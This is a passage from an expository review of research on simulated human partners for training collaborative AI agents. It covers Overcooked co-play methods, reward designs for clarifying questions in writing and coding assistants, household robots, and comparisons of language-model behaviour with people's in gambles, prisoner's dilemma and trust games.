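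A test like this can show that a collaborator copes with partners unlike those it trained with. Researchers can also change one trait at a time and repeat the game as often as necessary, which is impossible with people. But an average over three personalities weights them equally, and nobody knows what share of real players hesitate like the neurotic persona. Sheng and Paleja present the personas as controlled variation to complement the human study, which seems the right use for them. They also gave participants a questionnaire about extraversion and agreeableness, which could later show whether people with those traits play like the matching personas. The questionnaire didn't ask about anxiety, so it can't be used to check the neurotic persona.

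### Unfamiliar positions or unfamiliar partners

Varied partners might help only because they lead the collaborator into more varied positions. Gessler and colleagues' experiment with extra starting positions removed much of the failure with strangers in the original Overcooked, and they illustrate the idea with a simpler game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. The number is always odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob has to name the animal, and could be right every time whichever button Alice prefers. But when Bob trains by self-play, he learns only the few bulbs that his own Alice lights, and he fails with an Alice who prefers other buttons. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random gets a perfect score with every partner.

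In the original Overcooked, both players see the whole kitchen, so an agent can fetch onions because the pot is empty, without any idea of what its partner is like. This is a serious problem for studies that use the game to show the value of realistic or cleverly chosen partners. PopGen's collaborator loads about five onions per episode when its partner only serves and almost none when the partner loads them, but it could have learned to switch jobs from the state of the pot alone. To test this, one could train an agent by self-play from positions that PopGen's partners had produced. If that agent did as well as the collaborator, the partners' only contribution would have been those positions.

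Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to make this shortcut fail. Each cook sees only nearby squares, and in most of the new kitchens only one cook can see which recipe to make. Self-play agents develop private signals, such as leaving a particular ingredient on the middle counter. The table shows average scores in three of the new kitchens, where wrong deliveries lose points. "Strangers" in the table are agents from separate training runs of the same method.

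| How a stranger could learn the recipe | Self-play, with a copy | Self-play, with strangers | Extra starting positions, with strangers | Fictitious Co-Play, with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner pays to press a button that reveals it | 164 | −12 | −16 | 6 |
| By trial and error, from feedback on deliveries | 145 | −81 | −55 | 6 |
| By watching which ingredients the partner uses | 172 | 36 | 112 | 1 |

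Extra starting positions helped a lot in the third kitchen but left scores below zero in the first two. A cook cannot learn from starting positions alone what an unfamiliar partner means by putting an onion on the counter. Fictitious Co-Play did not solve the problem either, although Gessler and colleagues note that they used a small population.

These kitchens would be a better test for partners created by language models. Such a partner could be written to press the button whenever the recipe changes, or to demonstrate the recipe with the first ingredient, as a person might. But when the two players have to work out a signal during the game, the partner also has to adapt, so a script with one fixed habit would not be enough.

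### Changing the kitchen as well as the partner

Cross-Environment Co-Play, the November 2026 method from Zhang and colleagues described in the first section, varies self-play partners and kitchens together, without language models. Jha and colleagues had tried combining the two earlier, but it did not work well with a standard network. The new method adds a second task, predicting the next state of the game from the collaborator's own action and what has happened so far. Because the next state also depends on the partner's action, the collaborator's network needs some model of the partner to predict it well. Without this task, the collaborator did worse with unfamiliar agents.

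Training with varied partners matters even in a very simple game, in which two agents have to meet at one of two goals. When both the goals and the partner were new, an agent trained by self-play with many goal positions scored about half as much as one that had also trained with varied partners.

The collaborator's behaviour in Coordination Ring also partly answers the objection about positions. In one position, the collaborator holds an onion and can reach two pots. If its partner has played well so far, it tends to use the nearer pot and leave the other for the partner to finish. If the partner has played like a beginner, it tends to take the onion to the other pot, so that at least one soup gets finished. The kitchen looks the same in both cases, so the choice must depend on the partner's earlier play. With human partners, the network's estimate of their skill loosely matched how much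 experience they said they had with the game.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how differently the members of each population act in the same position. They took the entropy of the population's average policy and subtracted the average entropy of the individual policies:

diversity = H(average policy) − average of H(each policy)

The diversity score is zero if all the partners in a set act alike. In the two kitchens that people played in, CoMeDi's partners were the most varied, at 0.46 and 0.49. The partners used in Cross-Environment Co-Play were the least varied, at 0.25 and 0.33, yet the collaborator trained with them scored highest with people. The prediction task and training across many kitchens probably account for much of that lead. Even so, a designer cannot assume that the set of simulated partners with the higher diversity score will produce the better collaborator.

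## Simulated people in writing, coding and household assistance

Unlike a partner in Overcooked, a person who asks for help with an article, a program or the housework has a goal that the assistant cannot see. The person's first message usually reveals only part of it. The assistant learns more when it asks a question or when the person objects to a draft. The goal may also change, because people often work out what they want as they go.

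A coding assistant's success can depend more on getting missing details from the user than on its skill. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SWEET-RL*, asked language models to write short Python functions from general descriptions that omitted many details. GPT-4o wrote a correct function 16 per cent of the time when it had to answer at once, and 40 per cent of the time when it could first question a simulated human who had the finished code. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, succeeded 22 per cent of the time when it could ask questions, which was better than GPT-4o's result without them.

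Training a coding assistant to ask clarifying questions is hard because a reply with a question instead of code fails every test. The benefit appears several turns later, if the person answers usefully, and the training method has to trace it back to the question.

### How CollabLLM values a reply

Developers usually train chat models on ratings of single replies, which favour an answer that looks complete over a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead rate a reply by what happens after it. For each candidate reply, a program continues the conversation with a simulated user several times and scores the results. The average is the reply's multiturn-aware reward:

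MR(m | h, g) = average of R(h + m + f | g) over possible continuations f

Here m is the reply, h the conversation so far, g the user's goal and f a continuation. Wu and colleagues used three continuations of up to two further turns each. The score of a conversation has three parts:

R = S − min(λ × tokens, 1) + J

S compares the finished work with a reference solution. For code, it depends on whether the program passes its tests, and for articles, it measures how much of the wording matches a real article. The second part penalizes length, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), because the user has to read or write all of the text. J is a judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the assistant is.

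Suppose a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, without saying whether to keep common words such as "the". In reply A, the assistant writes the function at once and drops the common words. In reply B, it first asks whether to keep them. The numbers below are invented, except for λ = 0.0005, which Wu and colleagues used for code.

| | Reply A (code at once) | Reply B (question first) |
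|---|---|---|
| Final code passes, in three continuations | No, no, yes | Yes, yes, no |
| Tokens, and penalty | 1,600, so 0.8 | 1,200, so 0.6 |
| Judge's mark | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Scores | −0.4, −0.4, 0.6 | 1.1, 1.1, 0.1 |
| Average | −0.07 | 0.77 |

Training then makes the question more likely. Wu and colleagues describe a similar real case in which a judge of single replies scored the code higher, while the multiturn-aware reward scored the question much higher.

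A prompted GPT-4o mini simulates the user. In the writing task, its prompt includes the article that the user supposedly wants. The prompt tells it to be vague at first, make occasional spelling and factual mistakes, mention personal preferences, and end the conversation when it is satisfied or gives up.

The assistant is Llama 3.1 8B. The version in the table below was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the higher-reward reply in each pair more likely relative to the other. All results are from conversations with the simulated user.

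| Measure | Before training | Before training, but prompted to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article: match with the original wording (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: average pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Article: judge's mark for interactivity, out of 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 18.5 per cent in task performance, but this is relative to the prompted model's low scores. The absolute gains are between 1.8 and 4 points. The gain in interactivity is much larger but less convincing, because the judge gives its top mark only to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", and training had rewarded much the same behaviour.

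CollabLLM's conversations were also 8 to 18 per cent shorter than the prompted model's. The length penalty probably contributed little to this towards the end of the maths conversations, because it stops growing at 2,000 tokens and the average maths conversation was longer than that for every version of the model.

Part of what the assistant learned may be a general tendency to ask questions. Wu and colleagues gave a version trained only on code questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent before training. But it also answered only 72 per cent of the clear questions directly, down from 90 per cent.

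#### The writing study

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 per cent. People took longest with the prompted model, apparently because it asked unnecessary questions. Of the participants who used CollabLLM, 57 per cent rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39 per cent of those who used the original. Ratings of the original model fell later in the conversation, while CollabLLM's rose, although one participant complained of having to repeat information.

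This is good evidence that practice with a prompted simulator can produce an assistant that real people prefer. However, the study put people in a position much like the simulator's. They wrote notes about their topic beforehand and were instructed to share them gradually, just as the simulated user is prompted to be vague at first. They also had to complete at least eight exchanges, so they couldn't give up early on an assistant that kept asking questions, as a person in a hurry might.

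The study also compared CollabLLM only with untrained models, so it cannot separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of training in general, although training on immediate rewards worked less well in simulated tests. It also cannot show how much the choice of simulated user mattered. That would require an experiment where only the simulator differs, such as the one Suh and colleagues ran with 283 people.

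One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of". The assistant cannot do this for the simulated writer, which has the finished article from the start. If the assistant suggests an anecdote that a real writer would love but that the original article lacks, the match with the original falls, which lowers S. The judge's mark may offset some of this, but the largest part of the reward measures how well the assistant extracts a fixed goal rather than how well it helps someone form one.

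### What the simulated person knows

Three other projects from 2025 made different choices about what the simulated human knows. Zhou and colleagues built ColBench, a set of programming and web design tasks, and used it to test their training method, SWEET-RL. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces eight small training environments, called gyms. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserVille, where an assistant fixes software or looks up information for users with different habits.

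| Environment | What the simulated human knows | What earns reward | Test with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColBench | The finished code or web page | A working function, or a page that resembles the target, at the end only | None |
| UserRL | Depends on the gym, for example a secret word or the explanation of a strange story | Progress at each turn | Two guessing games |
| UserVille | A precise version of the request, and one preference about how the assistant should behave | The result, with adjustments for questions and for the preference | 33 people, on coding tasks |

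In ColBench's programming task, the simulated human reads the finished code and answers questions about it in plain language, but writes no code. In the design task, it compares the assistant's page with the target and describes the differences. Zhou and colleagues chose this arrangement because it keeps the answers accurate and makes the result easy to score. They acknowledge that a real partner might have only a general idea of the final product. A real client may well reply, "I hadn't thought about that," and an assistant trained in ColBench gets little practice with such answers.

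SWEET-RL does not use a live simulated human while it trains the assistant. Llama 3.1 8B first held 15,000 programming conversations with Llama 3.1 70B in the human's role. A second model, the critic, then learned from pairs of conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other, to score each turn. The critic can see the finished code, which the assistant never does, so it can tell whether a question is heading towards a missing detail. Its score for a turn is

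A = average over the turn's tokens of log(p_critic / p_start)

where p_critic is the probability that the trained critic gives to a token and p_start is the probability that the same model gave it before training. Dividing by the number of tokens is essential. Without that step, the assistant's replies became shorter and shorter, and its success rate fell to 4 per cent.

For each turn in the recordings, the assistant produced 16 possible replies, the critic ranked them, and DPO trained the assistant to favour the top half over the bottom half. This raised the success rate in programming from 22 to 40 per cent, equal to GPT-4o's. DPO on whole conversations, with no critic, reached only 34 per cent. A critic that could not see the finished code reached 31 per cent, so half of the gain came from showing the critic that code. In web design, the assistant's page was closer to the target than GPT-4o's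 in 48 per cent of cases, up from 34 per cent.

Qian and colleagues were more careful to limit what the simulated human knows. In IntentionGym, a person makes a vague request and the agent has to find out what is missing. One call to a language model writes the person's replies without access to the list of missing details. A second call, which has the list, decides which details the agent's question addressed. This keeps the simulated person from revealing the list, and it fits the earlier finding that removing hidden facts from the prompt is the surest way to keep a character from using them. But because the person's answers are improvised, they don't belong to a consistent goal that the agent could later fulfil.

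In PersuadeGym, the simulated person does change their mind. The person starts by strongly agreeing with a controversial statement, and the agent earns reward for each step towards strong disagreement. This is an odd exercise for an assistant, because it rewards the agent for changing the person's mind, while someone whose goal shifts during a task needs an assistant that adapts to the shift.

Qian and colleagues trained two small models on five of the gyms, with Qwen3-32B as the simulated human, and tested them on all eight with GPT-4o in that role. The larger one, Qwen3-8B, averaged 0.57, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.47) and GPT-4o (0.44). But in TelepathyGym, a guessing game it had not trained on, Qwen3-8B scored 0.56, behind GPT-4o (0.85).

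When real people replaced the simulated human in two of the gyms, the scores rose. In TelepathyGym, Qwen3-8B's success rate at guessing what the other player was thinking of rose from 56 to 78 per cent. In TurtleGym, where the agent has to explain a strange story, the smaller Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The simulated human had answered only "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while people treated the games as a shared effort and gave hints, such as that an event happened in the past but not very long ago.

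Here the sim-to-real gap favoured the agent, because the simulated human was less helpful than a real one. But the reported comparison includes only trained models, and hints like these would probably have helped an untrained model too. The result shows that the trained models can use more helpful answers than they received in training, but it doesn't show that training with the simulated human made them better at working with real people.

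### Rewards for asking questions

If training rewards only the final result, the assistant may ask the user too few or too many questions. The simplest remedy is to reward good questions directly. IntentionGym gives 1 point for uncovering a detail of high importance, 0.7 for medium and 0.4 for low, and deducts 0.2 for each additional detail that the same question covers. The deduction is meant to prevent broad requests such as "tell me everything you want", but it could also discourage a sensible question about two related details, such as the dates and destination of a trip.

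Direct payment requires a list of the details that matter. In TelepathyGym there is no such list, so a question earns nothing and only a correct guess counts. When Qian and colleagues credited each turn with only its own reward, training collapsed, because nearly every turn earned zero. It worked much better to score the whole conversation and credit every turn equally. The best score gave more weight to early progress:

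score = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one turn, and γ is at most 1. If γ were 0.9, a correct guess at the third turn would be worth 0.81, and one at the tenth turn only 0.39. The agent therefore scores higher when its questions narrow the possibilities quickly. With this score, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.57 across the gyms, compared with 0.51 when all turns counted the same.

Sun and colleagues looked at questions from the user's side, as a cost. Their simulated user, GPT-5 Nano, sorts each question by how hard it would be to answer. A question is low-effort if the precise version of the request contains the answer. It is medium-effort if the user has to think about it and then say "I don't know", and high-effort if the user would have to go and look at code or documents. The total reward is

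R = R_task + R_questions + R_preference

The assistant earns 0.05 if all its questions were low-effort, and loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. It earns another 0.05 for following the user's preference and loses points for violating it. There are 20 preferences, such as wanting no questions or wanting them all at the beginning, with 12 used for training and 8 kept for testing.

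Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model, to find the functions in a program that need changing. The table gives scores out of 100 for vague requests. "Low effort" is the share of sessions that demanded little of the simulated user. Sessions where the model answered wrongly without asking a question lower this share.

| Assistant | Finding the functions | Low effort | Follows preferences |
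|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no extra training | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained for the task alone | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| Trained with all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |

Training for the task alone made the assistant worse at following preferences than it was before training. The other two rewards fixed this with almost no loss in task performance. The assistant also learned to ask questions in all of its sessions with vague requests, up from half, while still rarely asking about precise ones. When four other language models played the user, its task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1.

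The question rewards had far less effect on the other task, a difficult web search. Adding them raised the share of low-effort sessions from 45 to 48 per cent, compared with a rise from 38 to 76 per cent in the function task. Part of the reason may be that the training formula limits each session's reward to between 0 and 1. A search answer is either right or wrong. A right answer already gets 1, so bonuses can't raise its reward. A wrong answer gets 0 whether it follows three annoying questions or none, so penalties can teach the assistant only in searches it gets right. In the function task, an answer can be partly right, which leaves more room for bonuses and penalties to change the reward.

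Thirty-three people with programming experience then tried to fix real software problems with the trained assistant, the original model or GPT-5, with 100 tasks for each assistant. They rated the trained assistant 3.75 overall, the original 3.45 and GPT-5 3.79. The trained assistant solved 71 per cent of the problems, about as many as the original (70 per cent) and fewer than GPT-5 (85 per cent), so people probably liked it for how it worked with them. It asked questions in 98 per cent of sessions, and participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79 per cent.

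The estimate of effort transferred less well to real people. High-effort questions stayed very rare in training, but with real people the assistant asked more such questions than either of the other models. Participants also criticised it for asking generic questions and for repeating itself when a detail was unavailable. They could see the full problem description and the correct fix. Most people who report a software fault would know less, so they would find even more of the questions hard to answer.

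### Training the simulated human instead

In all of these projects, the simulated human stays fixed while the assistant learns. *CoLa* (Sharma and Goldwasser, 2025) instead trains the simulated human, called the Guide, to get better work out of a fixed assistant, called the Reasoner. Neither knows the right answer. In one task, they have to sort words into four hidden groups, and the Guide suggests what to look at next.

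A person first worked through fewer than ten problems of each kind with GPT-4. GPT-4 then imitated the person's side on new problems, and Sharma and Goldwasser kept the conversations that ended in a correct solution. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on these conversations to play the Guide. Finally, they trained the Guide with PPO, using another small model to predict after each of the Guide's messages whether the conversation would succeed. The reward was 1 for a prediction of success and −1 for a prediction of failure.

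| Guide for GPT-4o mini | Word puzzles solved | Social questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 10.8% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after learning from conversations | 27.0% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, after reinforcement learning as well | 32.4% | 85.6% |

The gains are striking because the small model is poor at these puzzles by itself. An untrained Guide of the same size made results slightly worse on balance. Skill at directing an assistant therefore seems partly separate from skill at the task.

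Sharma and Goldwasser also had people guide Llama 3.2 3B through question-answering problems. The best trained Guide got more correct answers than the people did, but people used a wider range of strategies. For example, people often supplied some information and then asked the original question again in light of it, which the trained and prompted Guides never did.

This is useful in a program meant to get good answers, but it is a drawback in a simulated human. Very little of the Guide's training came from people, and the rest rewarded success whether or not a person would have worked that way. A new assistant that practised with this Guide could come to rely on well-judged hints that most users would not give. Sharma and Goldwasser did not train an assistant this way. Their Guide may be more useful for finding out what kind of direction a given assistant responds to.

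### Help around the house

Goals change more often over a day at home than in a single conversation. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to help the same household for days at a time. Its ten simulated humans each have a profile with lasting traits and a daily routine, and their intentions develop from hour to hour, based partly on a memory of earlier ones. A day runs from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. in 12 hourly steps. At each step the person has an intention made up of three or five smaller tasks. The robot sees only the first task and has to work out how to help with the rest.

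Before it acts, the robot guesses the person's intention and decides whether to ask about it, then does the same for the specific task. It can ask only a limited number of questions. Reinforcement learning trains the decision to ask, with a reward for good assistance and a penalty for each question. The robot stores the answers and the outcome for later days, so it should need fewer questions as it learns more about the person.

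He and colleagues measure this balance with a figure they call clarification utility:

U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that is right 60 per cent of the time without asking has a utility of 0.6. If it asks a question every two hours, it must be right more than 90 per cent of the time to do better. If it asks every hour, its utility cannot exceed 0.5, even if it is always right. The measure treats all questions as equally burdensome and all mistakes as equally bad, which may be reasonable when the robot is fetching a cup, but not when it is fetching medicine. Unlike this measure, the effort categories in UserVille distinguish between questions.

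PACT improved both accuracy and utility over robots that never ask questions. Some gain in accuracy is unsurprising, since the answers give the robot extra information. The gain in utility is more meaningful because utility includes a penalty for each question.

The robot's partners in these tests were all simulated. He and colleagues compared the simulated humans' behaviour with the routines of real users, which is more than most such studies do. But the robot also learns from how people answer questions. A person who makes tea at the right hour may still give a vague answer, or get tired of being asked on the third day, and a check on routines would not detect this.

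*Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Mehri Shervedani, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot with a single task, helping someone find an object at home by talking, pointing and opening drawers. The simulated human is a neural network, not a large language model, and was trained on recordings of older adults doing this task with nursing students. The robot learns the nursing student's part.

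The robot keeps track of three things: the type of object, its possible location, and the object itself. For each one, it records whether its belief is unknown, matches the person's or differs from it. Misunderstandings were rare in the recordings, so the researchers turned a quarter of the matches into mismatches during training. The robot first learned briefly from the nursing students' recorded actions, then by trial and error. It loses 1 point for each action, gains 2 for success and loses 2 for running out of time after 20 turns. It loses 50 for an action that makes no sense yet, such as checking a location before the person has mentioned one.

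Twelve healthy adults then completed 75 searches with a real robot and found the object in 96 per cent of the searches, in an average of 6.3 turns. Of 469 responses, 46 were inappropriate, and the trained policy caused only about 15 per cent of those. Most of the rest came from misheard speech, misread gestures or the participants' own actions.

An earlier robot with handwritten rules had succeeded 86 per cent of the time with seven people. This comparison somewhat overstates the new robot's improvement, because serious speech recognition errors had also fallen from 17 to 6 per cent. When the input was correct, the trained policy chose suitable responses 98 per cent of the time and the handwritten rules 97 per cent. The main achievement is therefore that a robot could learn from a simulated human what a designer had previously worked out by hand.

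The study doesn't describe its participants as older adults, so it leaves open whether a simulator built from older people's behaviour prepares a robot to help them. It may matter that older users speak differently or need longer to respond. The method also takes a lot of work to extend, because every new task needs its own recordings and its own simulator. Mehri Shervedani and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using a language model for general knowledge of language and a smaller set of recordings for how people behave in the task.

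## How closely simulated partners match real people

A simulated human might make the same choices as people on average, but vary too little from one simulated person to the next. It might also avoid the mistakes that people typically make, or stay polite about a partner's mistakes when a real person would get annoyed. Researchers have compared language models with people on each of these points, mostly in economic games and conversations with chat assistants. They did not train collaborators in these comparisons, so the results show how realistic a simulator is, but not how useful it is as a training partner.

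### Averages and spread

In the stag hunt, a simulator can match people's average behavior and still mislead a collaborator. Suppose half of all people always hunt the stag and the other half always take the hare, while the simulator flips a coin in every round. The people and the simulator both hunt the stag half the time on average. With the same payoffs as before (5 points for a shared stag, 0 for a lone stag hunter and 1 for a hare), the best response to the simulator is to hunt the stag in every round, for an average of 2.5 points per round. The simulator's past moves don't help predict its next one, so the collaborator learns to ignore them.

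With these people, however, the first move shows how they will play every later round. A collaborator that hunts the stag once and then copies its partner earns 50 points over ten rounds with a stag hunter and 9 with a hare hunter, an average of 29.5. The collaborator that trained with the coin-flipper earns 50 and 0, an average of 25. A language model with a high temperature can behave much like the coin-flipper, because temperature adds variation between answers without creating stable differences between simulated people.

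The Wasserstein distance is one measure that detects the problem. It is the average amount by which the values in one group would have to change to match those in the other. In the example, each real person hunts the stag in all or none of the rounds, while each simulated person does so in about half. The averages are the same, but the distance is about 0.5.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, used this measure on nine experiments about business decisions, such as how much stock to order. They gave the original instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama and Qwen models. The models mostly reproduced the effects found in people. For example, they ordered more stock when they had to pay for it themselves than when customers paid in advance. But the spread of their answers often differed from people's, even for the strongest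 models. Adjusting the temperature and similar settings reduced this mismatch more reliably than asking the models to reason step by step.

Other studies also found that language models' responses vary less than people's. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) discusses a number-guessing game in which GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, as people do, but chose the numbers in between much less often. Giving models personas does not necessarily make their responses more varied. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, most models answered five general-knowledge questions correctly whatever character the prompt described, while people's answers varied greatly.

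### Mistakes in choosing between gambles

A model that can produce the right answer may have trouble reproducing a person's wrong answer. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with choices between gambles. One option might pay $5 for certain and the other offer a 60 per cent chance of $10. Many people would take the $5, even though the second option has an expected value of $6 (the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability).

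The human choices came from a collection of about 13,000 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 of these problems. They asked the models to predict one participant's choice, to predict the share of participants who would choose each option, and to choose as if they were participants. Claude 3 Opus did only the first task. The table shows two correlations for the predictions that Claude 3 Opus and four other models made when reasoning step by step.

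| Model | Correlation with the option of higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with the option of higher expected value. All five models therefore predicted more rational choices than people made, and results were similar on the other two tasks. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its predictions became less rational and closer to people's choices.

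Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions followed neither people nor expected value closely. GPT-4 Turbo's predictions sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities. Reasoning raised the correlation with people for all four models that Liu and colleagues tested both ways, but it also raised the average squared error for three of them, probably because the models with reasoning gave the same answer every time they were given the same problem. Their predictions could then match the majority's choice but, as with a simulator at temperature 0, not the size of the majority.

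#### How people judge each other

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse task, inferring what someone likes from what they choose. People in an earlier psychology experiment had ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. For example, someone probably likes red sweets a lot if they take one instead of a blue and a green one together, but may not care if nothing else was on offer. A second version used electric shocks instead of sweets.

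People's rankings of the sweets correlated at 0.98 with those of a mathematical model that assumes people choose almost rationally. So people expect others to be rational, even though they often choose irrationally between gambles themselves. When reasoning step by step, GPT-4o ranked the choices much as people did, with a correlation of 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks.

This makes human judgement an unreliable check on a simulator, because a simulated person who is too rational may look convincing. Justus and Baber judged by eye that their models' paths in the stag hunt looked human, and that check could miss models that make good decisions too often. The result also suggests that a language model may be better at simulating how a partner interprets the collaborator's actions than how it chooses its own, since GPT-4o resembled people much more closely in interpreting choices than in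 making them. However, Liu and colleagues used different tasks for the two abilities and did not ask people to predict each other's gambles. The models they tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

Other studies suggest that the problem extends beyond gambles. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) reports that language models drifted towards the most profitable choices, and that neither different wording nor examples of human decisions fully restored the variety of human choices. In the stag hunt, Llama 3.1 70B agreed with expert judges far more often than ordinary players did. According to *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, GPT-4o, DeepSeek v2.5 and the larger Qwen models were less prone than people to most decision-making biases, but the exceptions included the tendency to rate oneself above average.

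### Cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, both earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. The players' interests conflict here, unlike in Overcooked, but repeated games show how a player treats a partner who has just defected.

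Language models differ widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. It gives a human average of about 37 per cent, but that figure comes from single-round games, whereas the models played ten rounds. How often people cooperate also depends on the game's format, so there is no single human rate for a simulator to match.

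A new version of a model can also behave very differently as a partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 per cent, while cooperation rose from 8.3 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. The 25 models behaved much more alike in coordination games. Mixing several models may therefore produce less varied partners for a shared task than the prisoner's dilemma results suggest.

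The models also differ from people in the last round, when a defector has no reason to fear retaliation. People's cooperation has usually fallen gradually to between 10 and 20 per cent by then, but Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth.

#### Partners who sometimes defect

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 against opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds at each probability. An opponent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time is somewhat like a well-meaning partner who sometimes makes mistakes.

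Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time unless its opponent always cooperated. Its play most resembled grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more forgiving, and their play most resembled always cooperating once the opponent cooperated more than about 60 per cent of the time.

In conditions that favour cooperation, people tend to use a mixture of grim trigger, which never cooperates again once the other player defects, and tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. Compared with this mixture, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgive too readily. Llama 3 matches grim trigger but not tit for tat, which lets cooperation resume after a defection. The comparison is loose because no people played the random opponents that the models faced. Fontana and colleagues took the human strategies from earlier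 studies with different partners and payoffs.

Llama 2's behavior also depended on how much of the game's history was in its prompt. Against an opponent who always defected, it soon began to defect as well. With the full history, it then drifted back and cooperated in every round after about the fiftieth, but with only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. Its apparent forgiveness may therefore just be poor use of a long prompt.

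#### Partners who keep changing

People also cooperate less with strangers they will not meet again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), a small study by two authors at a high school, compared five models with existing data from people who played 100 rounds. The people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when the partner kept changing.

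The models were Falcon 7B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi Mini MoE and Qwen 2.5 7B, all small and none recent. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions. Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93 to 88 per cent, while Phi's rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

This is weak evidence about the size of any model's response. Gao and Raffo seem to have run only one 100-round game for each model and condition, so the changes for Gemma and Phi could be chance. The model was also told that its opponent kept changing, when in fact it played an agent without memory. Gao and Raffo describe Phi's cooperation rate with a fixed partner as relatively close to people's, but their own figures are 28.0 per cent for Phi and 56.1 per cent for people. Qwen's result is clearer even with one run per condition, because it cooperated in all 200 rounds and so showed no sign of adjusting to its situation.

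### Trust

Trust games measure how much a player will risk on another person's goodwill. In the standard version, a player receives $10 and sends some of it to a partner. The partner receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave this game and several variants to GPT-4, three versions of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003 and several Llama 2 and Vicuna models, using 53 personas. They compared the results with earlier studies of people.

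Two of the comparisons each isolate a reason for trusting. In one, the partner either can or cannot return money, so the difference shows how much players count on getting something back. In the other, players choose between a fixed sum and a risk with a 46 per cent chance of paying off, where the outcome depends on either another person or a lottery.

| Situation | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
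| Average sent if the partner can return money | $6.00 | $6.90 |
| Average sent if the partner cannot | $3.60 | $6.30 |
| Took the risk when it depended on a person | 54% | 72% |
| Took the risk when it depended on a lottery | 29% | 21% |

GPT-4's trust changes in the same direction as people's but not to the same degree, although Xie and colleagues conclude that the two match closely. The prospect of a return raised the amount people sent by $2.40 and the amount GPT-4 sent by only $0.60. The preference for relying on a person instead of a lottery was 25 percentage points among people and 51 for GPT-4. A collaborative agent that practised with GPT-4 would have a partner that gives generously whether or not it can get anything back.

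Over repeated rounds, people usually return a fairly constant share of what they receive until the last round. Pairs of GPT-4 players did the same in 14 of 16 games, and pairs of GPT-3.5 players did so in 9. Xie and colleagues note that the human games varied a good deal, so a simulator that always followed the common pattern would be too uniform.

### Simulated customers

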